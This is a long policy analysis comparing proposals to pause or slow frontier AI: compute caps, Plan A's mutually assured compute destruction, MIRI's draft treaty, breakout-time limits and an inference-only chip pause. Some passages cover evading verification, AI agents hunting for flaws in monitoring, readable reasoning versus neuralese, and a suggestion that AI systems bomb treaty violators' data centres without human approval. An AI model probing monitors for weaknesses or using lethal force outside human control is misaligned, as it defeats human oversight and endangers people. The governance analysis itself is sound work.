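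*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* combines a hard cap on total research compute, a tax that rises as a company approaches that cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs. Officials could adjust all three as evidence came in.

A cap that leaves some research compute is much better for readiness than a complete ban. A pretraining team with 5% of its machines could keep running small experiments, which partly answers Kennedy's objection that good scientists won't wait for work that may never come. Under a complete ban, the company would be paying researchers who could no longer run experiments.

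The AI Futures Project would check these shares by placing auditors with extensive access inside each company to confirm that the inference was for outside customers. Otherwise a company could pay a supposed customer to generate training data with its models and send the data back, so the proposal would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on records of customers' use. If penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might suffice without auditors.

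It is less clear how much a cap would slow AI down. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which has been growing at a steady rate. In the model, progress depends on compute, which is also needed for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If compute grows half as fast, so does task length, and a doubling that took four months would take eight. But the model assumes that software cannot keep improving itself without more compute, which the paper acknowledges is contestable.

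*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that compute caps would slow algorithmic research much. It catalogues 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. About half could have been developed with only eight H100 chips. However, this count treats all innovations as equally important, and among those that took significant resources, the compute required has doubled every year. A cap might therefore slow research more over time.

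Companies would also worry about what they gave up. ChinaTalk argues that they would lose less ground than they might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. Its figures allow a rough calculation. If a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, and 16 is four doublings, then

13 months ÷ 4 = 3.25 months per doubling

Giving up half its research compute would shorten the United States' lead over China by about three months, and giving up 90% would shorten it by about 11 months. Eleven months is large compared with any estimate of the current lead, and the relationship between compute and lead may not hold for a cut that deep. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers also slowed down because they lacked new American models to learn from.

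The caps would presumably also lower the price of inference. According to SemiAnalysis's figures, training will take about 62% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026, which leaves at most 38% for serving customers. Raising the share for customers to 70% would increase the supply by over 80%, so the $200 million a week in the example might be far too high. Lower prices would make the cap more expensive for developers, but would also reduce the revenue they gave up by using their machines for safety research.

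### How fast the compute could switch back

If only a rule and an auditor keep a company's machines on inference, the company could probably move many of them back to research within days. Its staff would also be ready if they had kept working on the permitted share. The company might even start with an advantage. The AI Futures Project warns that developers could generate large amounts of training data before a pause and save it for later.

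Physical changes would make switching from inference to training slower and easier to detect. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with links of about 100 megabytes a second. Copying a one-terabyte model between racks takes 2.5 seconds at the first speed and almost three hours at the second. Inference can tolerate the slower links because each rack can answer requests largely by itself, but large training runs need the racks to exchange data constantly. Another method leaves the fast cables in place and taps them to verify that traffic stays below a limit, perhaps 100 kilobytes a second.

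Reconnecting a large cluster would take a lot of cabling and testing, which inspectors could see. But the chips would still be there, so the delay would probably be only weeks. The cable taps would cause even less delay, since the owner could remove or ignore them and accept that others would notice.

A fast switch back could also bring a sudden jump in capability. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the limit and progress can then catch up with where it would have been. A tax that officials lower in steps would be better at avoiding a sudden lifting than a cap that ends on a single day.

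### Using the pause for safety research

OpenAI made the best-known promise to give compute to safety. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the amount did not grow with the company. If OpenAI's compute grew tenfold, 2% of it would be enough to keep the promise.

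In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips. OpenAI could have argued that it still had time to keep its promise, since the four years had not run out, but the team no longer existed. Nobody outside the company could check how much compute the team had received, and OpenAI could use the chips for products instead.

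A pause on frontier training would remove one of those competing uses, but inference would still need chips. We also don't know how much compute safety researchers could use well. Monitoring can use a lot, as OpenAI's estimate of a 20% overhead in August 2026 shows, but it grows with the activity being monitored, so a developer doing less research needs less of it. The AI Futures Project says some research agendas also need large amounts of compute, and would let companies donate part of their safety share to outside nonprofits. Neither point establishes how much useful work a quarter of a gigawatt cluster would produce. Anthropic's transfers of staff to safety work in 2026 suggest that staff may be as scarce as compute.

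Some safety research also makes models more capable. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25% on safety advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them directly. Capabilities would then advance as if companies were spending 10% on them instead of the permitted 5%, so the restraint would be much weaker than it appears from the official shares.

The project's remedy is to make companies publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used the safety share for capabilities would then pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The rule would start with a small share, such as 5%, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and the share would rise to around 25% if the rule worked. But a company that had to publish everything might keep its most advanced methods out of its safety experiments, which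 would make the results less relevant to the models that matter. Auditors could approve exceptions case by case but make sure companies still published any progress on capabilities.

Publication also makes the safety option less useful for readiness. The pretraining engineers would stay on the payroll and keep running large experiments, but they would be using code that the company was willing to show its rivals. Some of the skills they need for a restart involve the code it would most want to hide.

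## Plan A: holding back software while compute keeps growing

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, proposes a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. It defines superintelligence as AI that is smarter than people in every way. Under the deal, called Plan A, the world would end a decade of restraint with about 10,000 times as much compute as it had at the start, whereas a developer that keeps its cluster busy with inference during a pause hopes to end with the same machines.

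Six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the plan as a year-by-year story. They recommend that governments adopt the deal but don't expect it to happen, and the story is their forecast of what would follow if it did. They think most AI policy proposals would stop looking plausible if someone had to write out how they would succeed in this way.

### What the deal would restrict

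Developers improve models by using more compute or better software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data. Plan A mainly restricts software, to prevent an intelligence explosion, meaning recursive self-improvement that speeds up with each round. It expects software to drive the explosion because new software can run on existing machines at once, whereas new chips need factories.

| Date in the story | What happens |
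|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to the deal |
| 2030 | Software progress pauses just short of an intelligence explosion, which would otherwise have led to superintelligence |
| 2033 | World compute reaches about 100 times its 2030 level |
| Mid-2030s | The governments pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts |
| 2040 | World compute reaches about 10,000 times its 2030 level, and superintelligence arrives |

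Companies could still study new algorithms but would have to publish them, according to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan. A "Consortium" of the participating governments would decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not a listed author, describes the other main limit in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A*. Existing companies would go on training and selling models below a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same rate. With software held back, most of the improvement would come from compute.

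Under Plan A's publication rule, "total research transparency", companies would publish their training code and algorithms but keep their weights secret. Outsiders and foreign governments could then spot dangerous research early, and dozens of companies in many countries could catch up with today's leaders.

To verify the deal, the two governments would start with the few companies that design and make AI chips, and would inspect where every new chip went. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other side could audit. Alexander reports the project's estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the monitoring hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The technology is not ready. Alexander,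 who has recommended grants to organisations building it, thinks it would take one to two years.

The same equipment could let governments read what people ask their AI systems. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post, says the plan would guarantee that consumer use goes unrecorded on only 100,000 H100 chips' worth of compute worldwide, while allowing up to 100 billion chips' worth without that guarantee. One of the plan's authors replied that the deal would still work if the guarantee covered a much larger share of compute.

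### Why the authors want more compute

Plan A lets compute keep growing partly because governments can see it. Someone can copy an algorithm in seconds and run it on hidden chips, but a large data centre needs buildings and a power supply. If AI has to improve during the restraint, Plan A favours improvement through compute, which inspectors can count.

Extra compute would also let developers choose safer methods that are less efficient. Many current models reason in written steps that people can read. Models might work better if they reasoned in internal numbers, called neuralese, but then nobody could follow their reasoning. A developer with plenty of compute can keep using the readable method even if it is less efficient. Forethought agrees that this is a substantial advantage.

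A deal that lets companies sell more AI every year should also meet less resistance than one that closes their data centres. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo said in Semafor's *View*. Alexander describes the economy growing by double-digit or even triple-digit percentages each year once AI can do most office work, though these forecasts are very speculative.

The project doesn't want the restraint to last much longer than a decade, for two reasons. It estimates a chance of about 50% that such a deal would break down or weaken seriously in its first ten years. It also calculates that a government hiding 1.5% of its compute would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion on its own.

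This makes Plan A by far the largest capacity hedge among the proposals for AI restraint. Researchers would still be studying algorithms, and a country that left the deal in 2040 could have thousands of times the compute it had in 2030. It would be as if Iran had promised not to enrich uranium but kept installing centrifuges. The country's restart and breakout times would both be very short.

### How mutually assured compute destruction would work

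Because breakout times would be so short, the authors want each side to be able to destroy the other's new machines. They call this mutually assured compute destruction, after the mutually assured destruction that is supposed to deter nuclear war. It would work like this:

1. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States. Each country can easily attack the other's machines and would struggle to defend its own.
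2. American chips run only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips need the same from the United States.
3. Each country keeps a smaller stock of compute in "cold storage", out of the other's reach. The stocks follow the shares countries held before the deal, which were 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else.
4. If one country detects that the other has broken the deal, it stops sending the messages and destroys the other's data centres. The owner may also wreck them as its staff leave, so that nobody can seize them.
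5. The other country responds in kind, and both fall back on their cold storage.

Chip factories and robots could quickly replace lost data centres, so the plan confines them to special economic zones that the other side could also destroy.

The "continue" messages work like the reversed vote in the Iran snapback. If the rival does nothing, the machines stop, without the 30-day wait. If everything worked, a defector would lose most of its compute and gain little, and any race that followed would start with far less compute than the deal had allowed. But even with the machines destroyed, both sides would still know how to use ten years of published algorithms.

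### The dry tinder objection

Forethought compares the new compute to dry tinder, which would make a fire spread much faster if the deal broke down. Its figures come from the plan's own supplement on compute, which has the world's stock growing about fivefold a year at first and by between 25% and 100% a year from 2034. With growth of about 60% a year in the later period, the total comes to

by 2033: 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times the 2030 level

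by 2040: 125 × 5 × 1.6⁶ ≈ 10,000 times the 2030 level

Forethought rounds this to a hundredfold increase by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The second increase could be anywhere from about 20-fold to 300-fold, depending on growth after 2034.

The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would then make it 25 times faster (5 × 5), and a 10,000-fold increase about 600 times faster (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625). An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take

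365 ÷ 25 ≈ 15 days in 2033

365 ÷ 625 ≈ 0.6 days in 2040

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and the second result applies one modelling estimate across four successive tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, the explosion would take about three months in 2033 and 23 days in 2040. The 2040 explosion would still be shorter than the 30 days the Security Council had to consider a complaint about Iran.

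Unused software would add to the problem. The Consortium would ban dangerous algorithms after companies had published them, so a defector could start using all of them at once. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also acquire enough compute to defect.

Forethought concludes that the pause would be unstable, because a government that feared a rival could reach superintelligence within a week might decide to go first. It also concludes that if the deal collapsed, the race would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried Plan A. How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster adds little risk. The added risk should matter more to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion, because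 Plan A could remove that shortage.

### Whether either side would carry out the threat

Mutually assured compute destruction is supposed to solve this problem, but it can work only if the response is faster than the intelligence explosion. If detection takes several days, the defector may already have superintelligence, or may have copied its weights and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres. It could also use millions of AI agents to look for flaws in the monitoring. Forethought proposes limiting AI systems everywhere so that they refuse such work, though it concedes that people improving the monitoring would also need to look for flaws.

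*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a dangerous training run has no signal as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, which radar can detect. Governments would probably rely on a panel of experts who often disagree. Leaders might also destroy data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' compute.

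Destroying the machines could be difficult as well. A defector might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and send troops to guard its data centres. Forethought suggests banning each country's forces from the region where its own machines are. A third power would make destruction harder. If Europe reached the frontier and built some data centres near the United States and some near China, neither country could disable all of Europe's compute alone. The United States would have to trust China to disable the data centres near China.

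Forethought worries most that a government able to destroy its rival's machines might choose not to. Nuclear powers hold back because each knows that the other would retaliate. By the same logic, each side would spare a defector's data centres to save its own, so the threat would protect the defector. Suppose the United States broke the deal and China found out. If China carried out the threat, both countries would lose their data centres, factories and robots, which by then might be most of their economies. China would also fall further behind in relative terms. In the plan's figures for 2040, China has 20% of world compute and the United States 35%, but China has only a tenth as much compute in cold storage as the United States.

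Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* raises the opposite worry, that someone would destroy the machines too readily. Nuclear forces can survive a first strike, so their owner can wait, but owners of vulnerable data centres would feel pressure to act before they lost them. Friedman expects this to encourage pre-emptive attacks, seizure and mistakes during false alarms. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though both governments would have to agree to become targets.

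Forethought suggests dealing with hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the treaty, without human approval. That would deal with the delay but make Friedman's false alarms much more dangerous. If the explosion takes less than a day, it is hard to see how any arrangement could leave time both to check an alarm and to act on it. Slower growth in compute would leave more time for both.

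### Replies and alternatives

Forethought raised this objection on a draft, so the authors knew about it before they published. One of them has written that the accumulated compute could easily make a failed slowdown riskier than no slowdown, so planning for its destruction is essential. This author argues that putting the data centres in Mongolia and Canada makes it more likely that they would be destroyed, and peacefully. A government that could not hold its data centres there would destroy them and leave. If they were far from the rival, an attack on them might start a war, or the rival might not bother to attack. This reasonably answers doubts about whether the machines could be destroyed, but it does less to explain why a government would accept the economic cost.

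In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) acknowledged that the authors were still very uncertain about the best strategy and invited others to write competing scenarios. The authors do not seem to have dropped compute growth from their plan since then. But in December Lifland named either Plan A or Plan S as a deal worth negotiating. Plan S is a much stricter halt, along the lines of a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

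Forethought would start the other way round, by banning new compute and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. It isn't sure that this is safer, but thinks it would be easier to reverse. Governments that let software improve first could add data centres later if they needed them, whereas those that expanded hardware first would have to demolish valuable data centres and factories to switch. A participant in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion proposed something similar, called Plan A*, and thought that heavy limits on the supply of compute would often gain 15 to 30 years by themselves.

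Readers who replied to Forethought objected that software progress is less predictable than hardware progress. Someone might discover a method that needs far less data or compute, and regulators would find such a method harder to govern than a data centre. The argument from reversibility also has a gap, because although governments could easily move from software to hardware, they could not undo the software progress made in the meantime. Once thousands of researchers understand an algorithm, governments cannot take it back in the way they could demolish a data centre.

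Plan A has the same weakness because it requires researchers to publish. One commenter in the launch discussion feared that open research would produce an algorithm efficient enough to create superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted legal limits on sharing such work. One author was open to stricter limits if there were political will for them, but thought that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe.

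On balance, Forethought's case for starting with limits on compute looks better. Plan A relies on an untested threat that has to work fastest in the later years, when carrying it out would cost the most. However, if Chinese or American covert projects could easily steal and use new algorithms, even slow software progress would be dangerous, and the extra compute might be worth the risk.

### Pause first, resume if talks fail

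Plan A begins with a deal in 2029. On 1 December 2026, in his response to Amodei's essay, Lifland set out what the project thinks the United States should do before there is one:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. Resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race to superintelligence "come what may".
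4. In that case, develop AI as slowly as possible without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down.

This is an escape clause for a single country, with a pause as the default. Lifland puts negotiation first because he thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, and the American lead is much shorter than that. He therefore disagrees with what he takes to be Amodei's view, that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small.

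The advice depends on judging whether talks have failed, what China's leaders intend and how close Chinese developers are. Talks seldom end with agreement on whether they have failed, as the failed talks with Iran in 2025 showed. American officials who wanted to end the pause could say China was stalling, while those who wanted to keep it could always ask for another round of talks. China's intentions would be even harder to judge, because a government preparing to race would have good reason to keep talking.

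The gap between the two countries is easier to measure, but probably not precisely enough. As a rough guide,

longest safe pause = American lead − time needed to notice Chinese progress − restart time

Suppose the United States would need two months to learn about a new Chinese model and half a month to restart. With a lead of seven months, the average in Epoch AI's data, it could pause for four and a half months. Epoch's range runs from four to 14 months, which would allow a pause of between six weeks and almost a year. This assumes that Chinese developers keep up their pace while the United States is paused.

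The two-month figure is a guess, and it could be far too low. Public benchmarks cover only models that developers release or let others test. A Chinese company close to overtaking the United States could keep its best model private, so the benchmarks might show a safe American lead when that lead had almost disappeared. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign AI compute without the other country's help, which suggests that it doesn't think they can do this well enough yet. Such monitoring might reveal a large new cluster but not a better algorithm. The United States could end up treating secrecy as evidence for lack of anything better, as Hull did in 1938.

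*America First*, an essay asking whether the United States could pace AI alone, points out that the country needs Chinese cooperation only if China would otherwise overtake it. If most Chinese progress depends on following American models, the danger point might never come, and the advice would be easy to follow for much longer than the formula suggests.

Pausing first could also weaken the American negotiating position. In the Plan A story, China has a reason to sign because it is losing the race and wants an enforced tie. If the United States had already stopped, China would have less to fear from refusing. The United States could keep pressure on China by holding its teams and machines ready, so that Chinese leaders expected it to resume if they delayed. But this readiness would also make it easier for a later president to abandon the talks.

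### Disagreement over relative power

Even if both governments feared superintelligence, they might not agree on how strong each should be during the deal. In a forum post written before Plan A, alesziegler argued that China would accept an equal ceiling on capability but probably not a lower one, because it has caught up in many technologies since 1990 and expects to do so again. Plan A largely meets this demand, since the ceiling is the same for both countries, the algorithms are public, and China's compute rises from a tenth of the American level to more than half.

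Those concessions are what Forethought dislikes most after the dry tinder. If the deal failed and nobody carried out the destruction, China would be much closer to winning the race than it is now. Forethought fears that a Chinese victory would lead to a single global dictator, though it thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of dictatorship.

China might not think it needs the concessions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in models at about eight months, but notes that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other kinds of manufacturing. Chinese leaders may see no reason to accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid falling behind. In reply, one of the plan's authors conceded that the argument for Chinese participation would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not realise that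 a gap of a few months could be fatal, but said the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

According to the same critique, the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements short of destruction. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want a ban because they rely on testing models before release, while Chinese regulators see no problem. The president and Xi Jinping shout at each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. The author replied that even this was better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose something better. Voting is one alternative, but any voting rule would have to set how much each country's vote counted, which would lead to another argument about relative power.

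The same argument would arise over the fallback. By signing, China would accept returning to a tenth of America's compute if the deal collapsed, and the United States would accept China's compute rising to more than half of America's over a decade.

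## Proposed agreements that make restarting slow

Plan A would leave both countries able to restart very quickly and relies on the threat of destruction to deter them. Other proposals would make restarting slow. Their supporters think a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone, so a country that resumed training would endanger all the countries that had held back. They want a restart to take a long time, or at least to be conspicuous enough for others to stop it.

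### A halt led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has the strictest plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty for a halt that has no end date and might last decades. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring. The conditions for lifting the halt might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus among researchers that their methods work.

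The draft bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the cap allows. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility, where the chips could still run existing models.

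The proposed agreement also bans research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. Without the ban, the same cap would permit more capable models every year, and inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller clusters.

Governments would interview researchers and monitor where they worked. MIRI also wants the coalition to fund jobs in safer research for former AI developers. One precedent is a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work. This agreement would probably break up the training teams that a company pausing alone would try to keep together.

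### What a country would lose by leaving

Article XV of the draft lets a country withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Many arms control treaties use the same words, but what follows in the draft is unusual:

1. The country gives 12 months' notice.
2. During those months, it helps the other members certify that it will be unable to build or use dangerous AI systems after it leaves.
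3. It moves its monitored chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips out of its territory, to a place under control that the Executive Council has approved, or makes them permanently unusable.
4. After it leaves, other countries may still take "protective actions" against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

Protective actions include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, countries are supposed to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. A country that uses force must publicly state its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action.

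A country could therefore leave the agreement and still have neither permission to resume frontier training nor the machines to do it. Scher and colleagues say these requirements go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires only that a departing state give 90 days' notice and state its reasons.

Scher and colleagues mention several ways to make leaving the agreement even harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Two other options resemble parts of Plan A: new chips could need regular approval from several governments, and countries could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. The draft includes none of these measures because Scher and colleagues wanted to keep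 its deterrents to a minimum.

### Why the draft makes leaving so hard

If superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, a country's decision to resume development affects other countries' security as well as its own. MIRI expects members to hold most of the world's AI hardware, so a departing member could be much more dangerous than a country that never joined. Other governments that had their own chips and doubted they could stop the departing country might then join the race.

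North Korea left the NPT and went on building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. Article XV is meant to remove a country's chips before it leaves, so that the agreement doesn't rely on punishment alone.

A snapback or escape clause releases the injured party from its obligations when a rival cheats. MIRI's draft agreement instead gives the injured party help in stopping the violation. A country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. Scher and colleagues hope this process is fast enough that countries will wait for a ruling before they act.

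The arrangement looks weakest when the United States or China is accused of cheating. A surprise inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Each might also learn of the other's cheating through its own intelligence, but its strongest remedy would be to attack a nuclear power's data centres.

Article XV has the same weakness. Under it, a departing superpower would have to let its main rival help supervise the removal of its chips. A government that thought its supreme interests were at stake would probably refuse and expel the inspectors. Its chips would still work because they had been running existing models.

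Scher and colleagues considered having the world decommission its AI chips, and the factories that make them, from the start. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure for superintelligence. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they rely on verification and enforcement to deal with the shorter breakout time.

### Limits set by breakout time

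A proposal published in September 2026, before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, would base an AI agreement on breakout time. Just as the Iran deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb, officials would limit models and chips so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, such as AI that can improve itself without human help or AI that would enable attacks with biological weapons.

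A limit just below the dangerous level would leave too little warning. A better model speeds up work on its successor, whereas enriched uranium does not help a country enrich more uranium. Developers would therefore cover the last fifth of the distance to dangerous capabilities faster than the fifth before it, so even a model that is safe to use could be too close to them.

This acceleration also makes breakout time hard to estimate. The proposal aims for a true breakout time of at least one year, so that slow institutions can react. If estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, then

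36 months ÷ 3 = 12 months

12 months ÷ 3 = 4 months

An agreement designed for a three-year restart delay would still leave a year in the worst case, while one designed for a one-year delay might leave only four months. The one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary, as the proposal notes.

Officials could lengthen breakout time by permitting only weaker models or fewer chips, and they would adjust both limits as technology changed. For example, if someone leaked a method that made algorithms 20% more efficient, officials might ban the best permitted model and fall back on an earlier one. If someone released a forbidden model that anyone could download, officials could reduce the number of chips each owner was allowed. MIRI's draft would also let its technical body adjust its limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change would last 30 days unless the Executive Council objected.

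Banning a model under the breakout proposal would mean destroying its weights. The writer's instinct is to begin with at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, because developers may be only one to two years from fully autonomous self-improvement. But models that people have already downloaded would remain, and the writer puts the best of these six to eight months behind the leading closed models. If developers had to start again from there and progressed at today's pace, breakout time would be between

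12 + 6 = 18 months and 24 + 8 = 32 months

Destroying the weights of every closed frontier model might therefore still not delay a restart by two years, and officials would have to limit chips as well.

Deleting weights is irreversible, but a developer that kept its data, code and staff could train a similar model again. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* quotes William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Training would take longer with fewer chips. Cheating is a bigger problem, because weights are easy to copy and hide, and no inspector could prove that every copy was gone. A developer that secretly kept a copy would still have its best model, while those that complied would lose months of work.

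Agreeing on the target would also be hard. Unlike uranium enrichment, AI has no accepted formula for breakout time, and Amodei and Lifland disagreed widely about the effect of a single six-week delay. A company might have to destroy its most valuable product each time officials shortened their estimate of breakout time, so it would have a strong incentive to dispute the forecast or hide a new algorithm.

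### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, Fithian and more than two dozen other researchers proposed a pause of about ten years that would depend less on rules about how people use chips, because most chips would eventually be unable to train new models. They call it a "hardwired pause", and it would work like this:

1. Governments find and register the existing chips that can train frontier models, and verify that nobody is using them to do so.
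2. Chip factories stop making such chips and produce inference-only chips instead.
3. As the new chips become available, governments phase out the old ones.

Inference-only chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher who worked on the proposal, told Nautilus that designers could also make the chips run only approved models. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write that one way to do this is to build an approved model's architecture and weights into the chip.

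Such chips already exist. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that one of them, the Taalas HC1, has ten times the performance of a graphics processor, the usual type of AI chip. Few buyers want a chip that can run only one model when a better model may appear within months, but a long pause on new models would largely remove that drawback.

The plan depends on there being few companies that can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and it gets their mirrors from one German supplier, Zeiss. In an article for Mint, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue that a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond today's frontier models, and would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing something else, such as inference.

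The pause would be easiest to abandon at the beginning, when most of the world's AI chips could still train new models. Restarting would take longer as these chips wore out or governments removed them. Under Plan A, by contrast, a restart would become more dangerous every year.

Better algorithms could undo this protection. If the computation needed for a given capability went on falling threefold each year, then after ten years a run that now needs 100,000 chips would need

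100,000 ÷ 3¹⁰ ≈ 2 chips

Without new training chips, progress would probably be much slower than that, but it might not stop, since Barnett's findings suggest that many innovations need very little compute. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge in Mint that more efficient training would make cheating easier to hide, and say that how long the pause can last depends partly on how fast efficiency improves. A ten-year pause would therefore probably need research limits like those in MIRI's draft.

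### What could be undone

The steps in these proposals differ a great deal in how hard they would be to reverse.

| Step | What it would take to reverse |
|---|---|
| Putting chips under monitoring | Expelling the inspectors |
| Surrendering chips on leaving MIRI's agreement | Obtaining new ones while the other members control most of the supply |
| Deleting a model's weights | Training a similar model again, unless someone kept a copy |
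| Making only inference chips | Making training chips again and installing them in data centres |
| Building a model into a chip | Replacing the chip |
| Moving researchers to other fields | Hiring and training new teams |

The hardwired pause might be easier to reverse than it sounds. The chip factories would stay open, their engineers would keep making advanced chips, and the data centres would keep their power supplies. If governments decided to resume, manufacturers could go back to making training chips, perhaps using their old designs. The switch would take time and be hard to hide, but it would probably take much less than the decade Scher and colleagues expect if countries also dismantled the factories.

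Skills might take longer to recover. If an AI team did no relevant work for ten years and forgot as quickly as Lockheed's aircraft builders did in Benkard's estimate, it would have less than 1% of its experience left. This extrapolates well beyond the period he studied. The hardwired pause could preserve some skills, though, because it allows "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared work under international supervision. These sites would help people learn whether it was safe to resume, but a host country that seized one would have a head start.

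Building a model into a chip would also prevent researchers from simply replacing its weights if they later found a dangerous flaw in them. Governments might then have to choose between tolerating the flaw and scrapping the hardware. Eichengreen and his co-authors also warn that developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them. Those companies would then have a reason to lobby for a longer pause, even if it was safe to end it.

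### Finke's case for four months' notice

A treaty that makes restarting slow still needs a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined nine earlier agreements on arms and the environment. None specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most of their termination provisions concerned countries that wanted to leave before then.

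Finke proposes "relaxation conditions", which would raise a limit on training compute once the parties had met them. A good condition should accurately reflect whether the risk has fallen, be verifiable by everyone, leave governments enough freedom, and preferably have a successful precedent. Finke finds no type of condition that does well on all four. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but a poor guide to risk. Progress in safety research is a better guide but is harder to verify and has little precedent. A long period without AI accidents would be easy to verify, but someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause an accident on purpose.

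Finke therefore recommends limiting training compute for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could also withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a data centre. Members need to be free to resume before that country catches up. The fastest planned gigawatt data centre would take 12 months, but one developer has completed a frontier facility in about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free by the time even the fastest project was ready. Among the 86 international agreements in a 2010 study by Koremenos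 and Nau, a four-month notice period would be at the 28th percentile, so most required longer notice.

The calculation leaves out the time needed to discover the data centre and restart training. With the two months for detection and half a month for restarting from the earlier example, a member could resume

2 + 4 + 0.5 = 6.5 months after construction began

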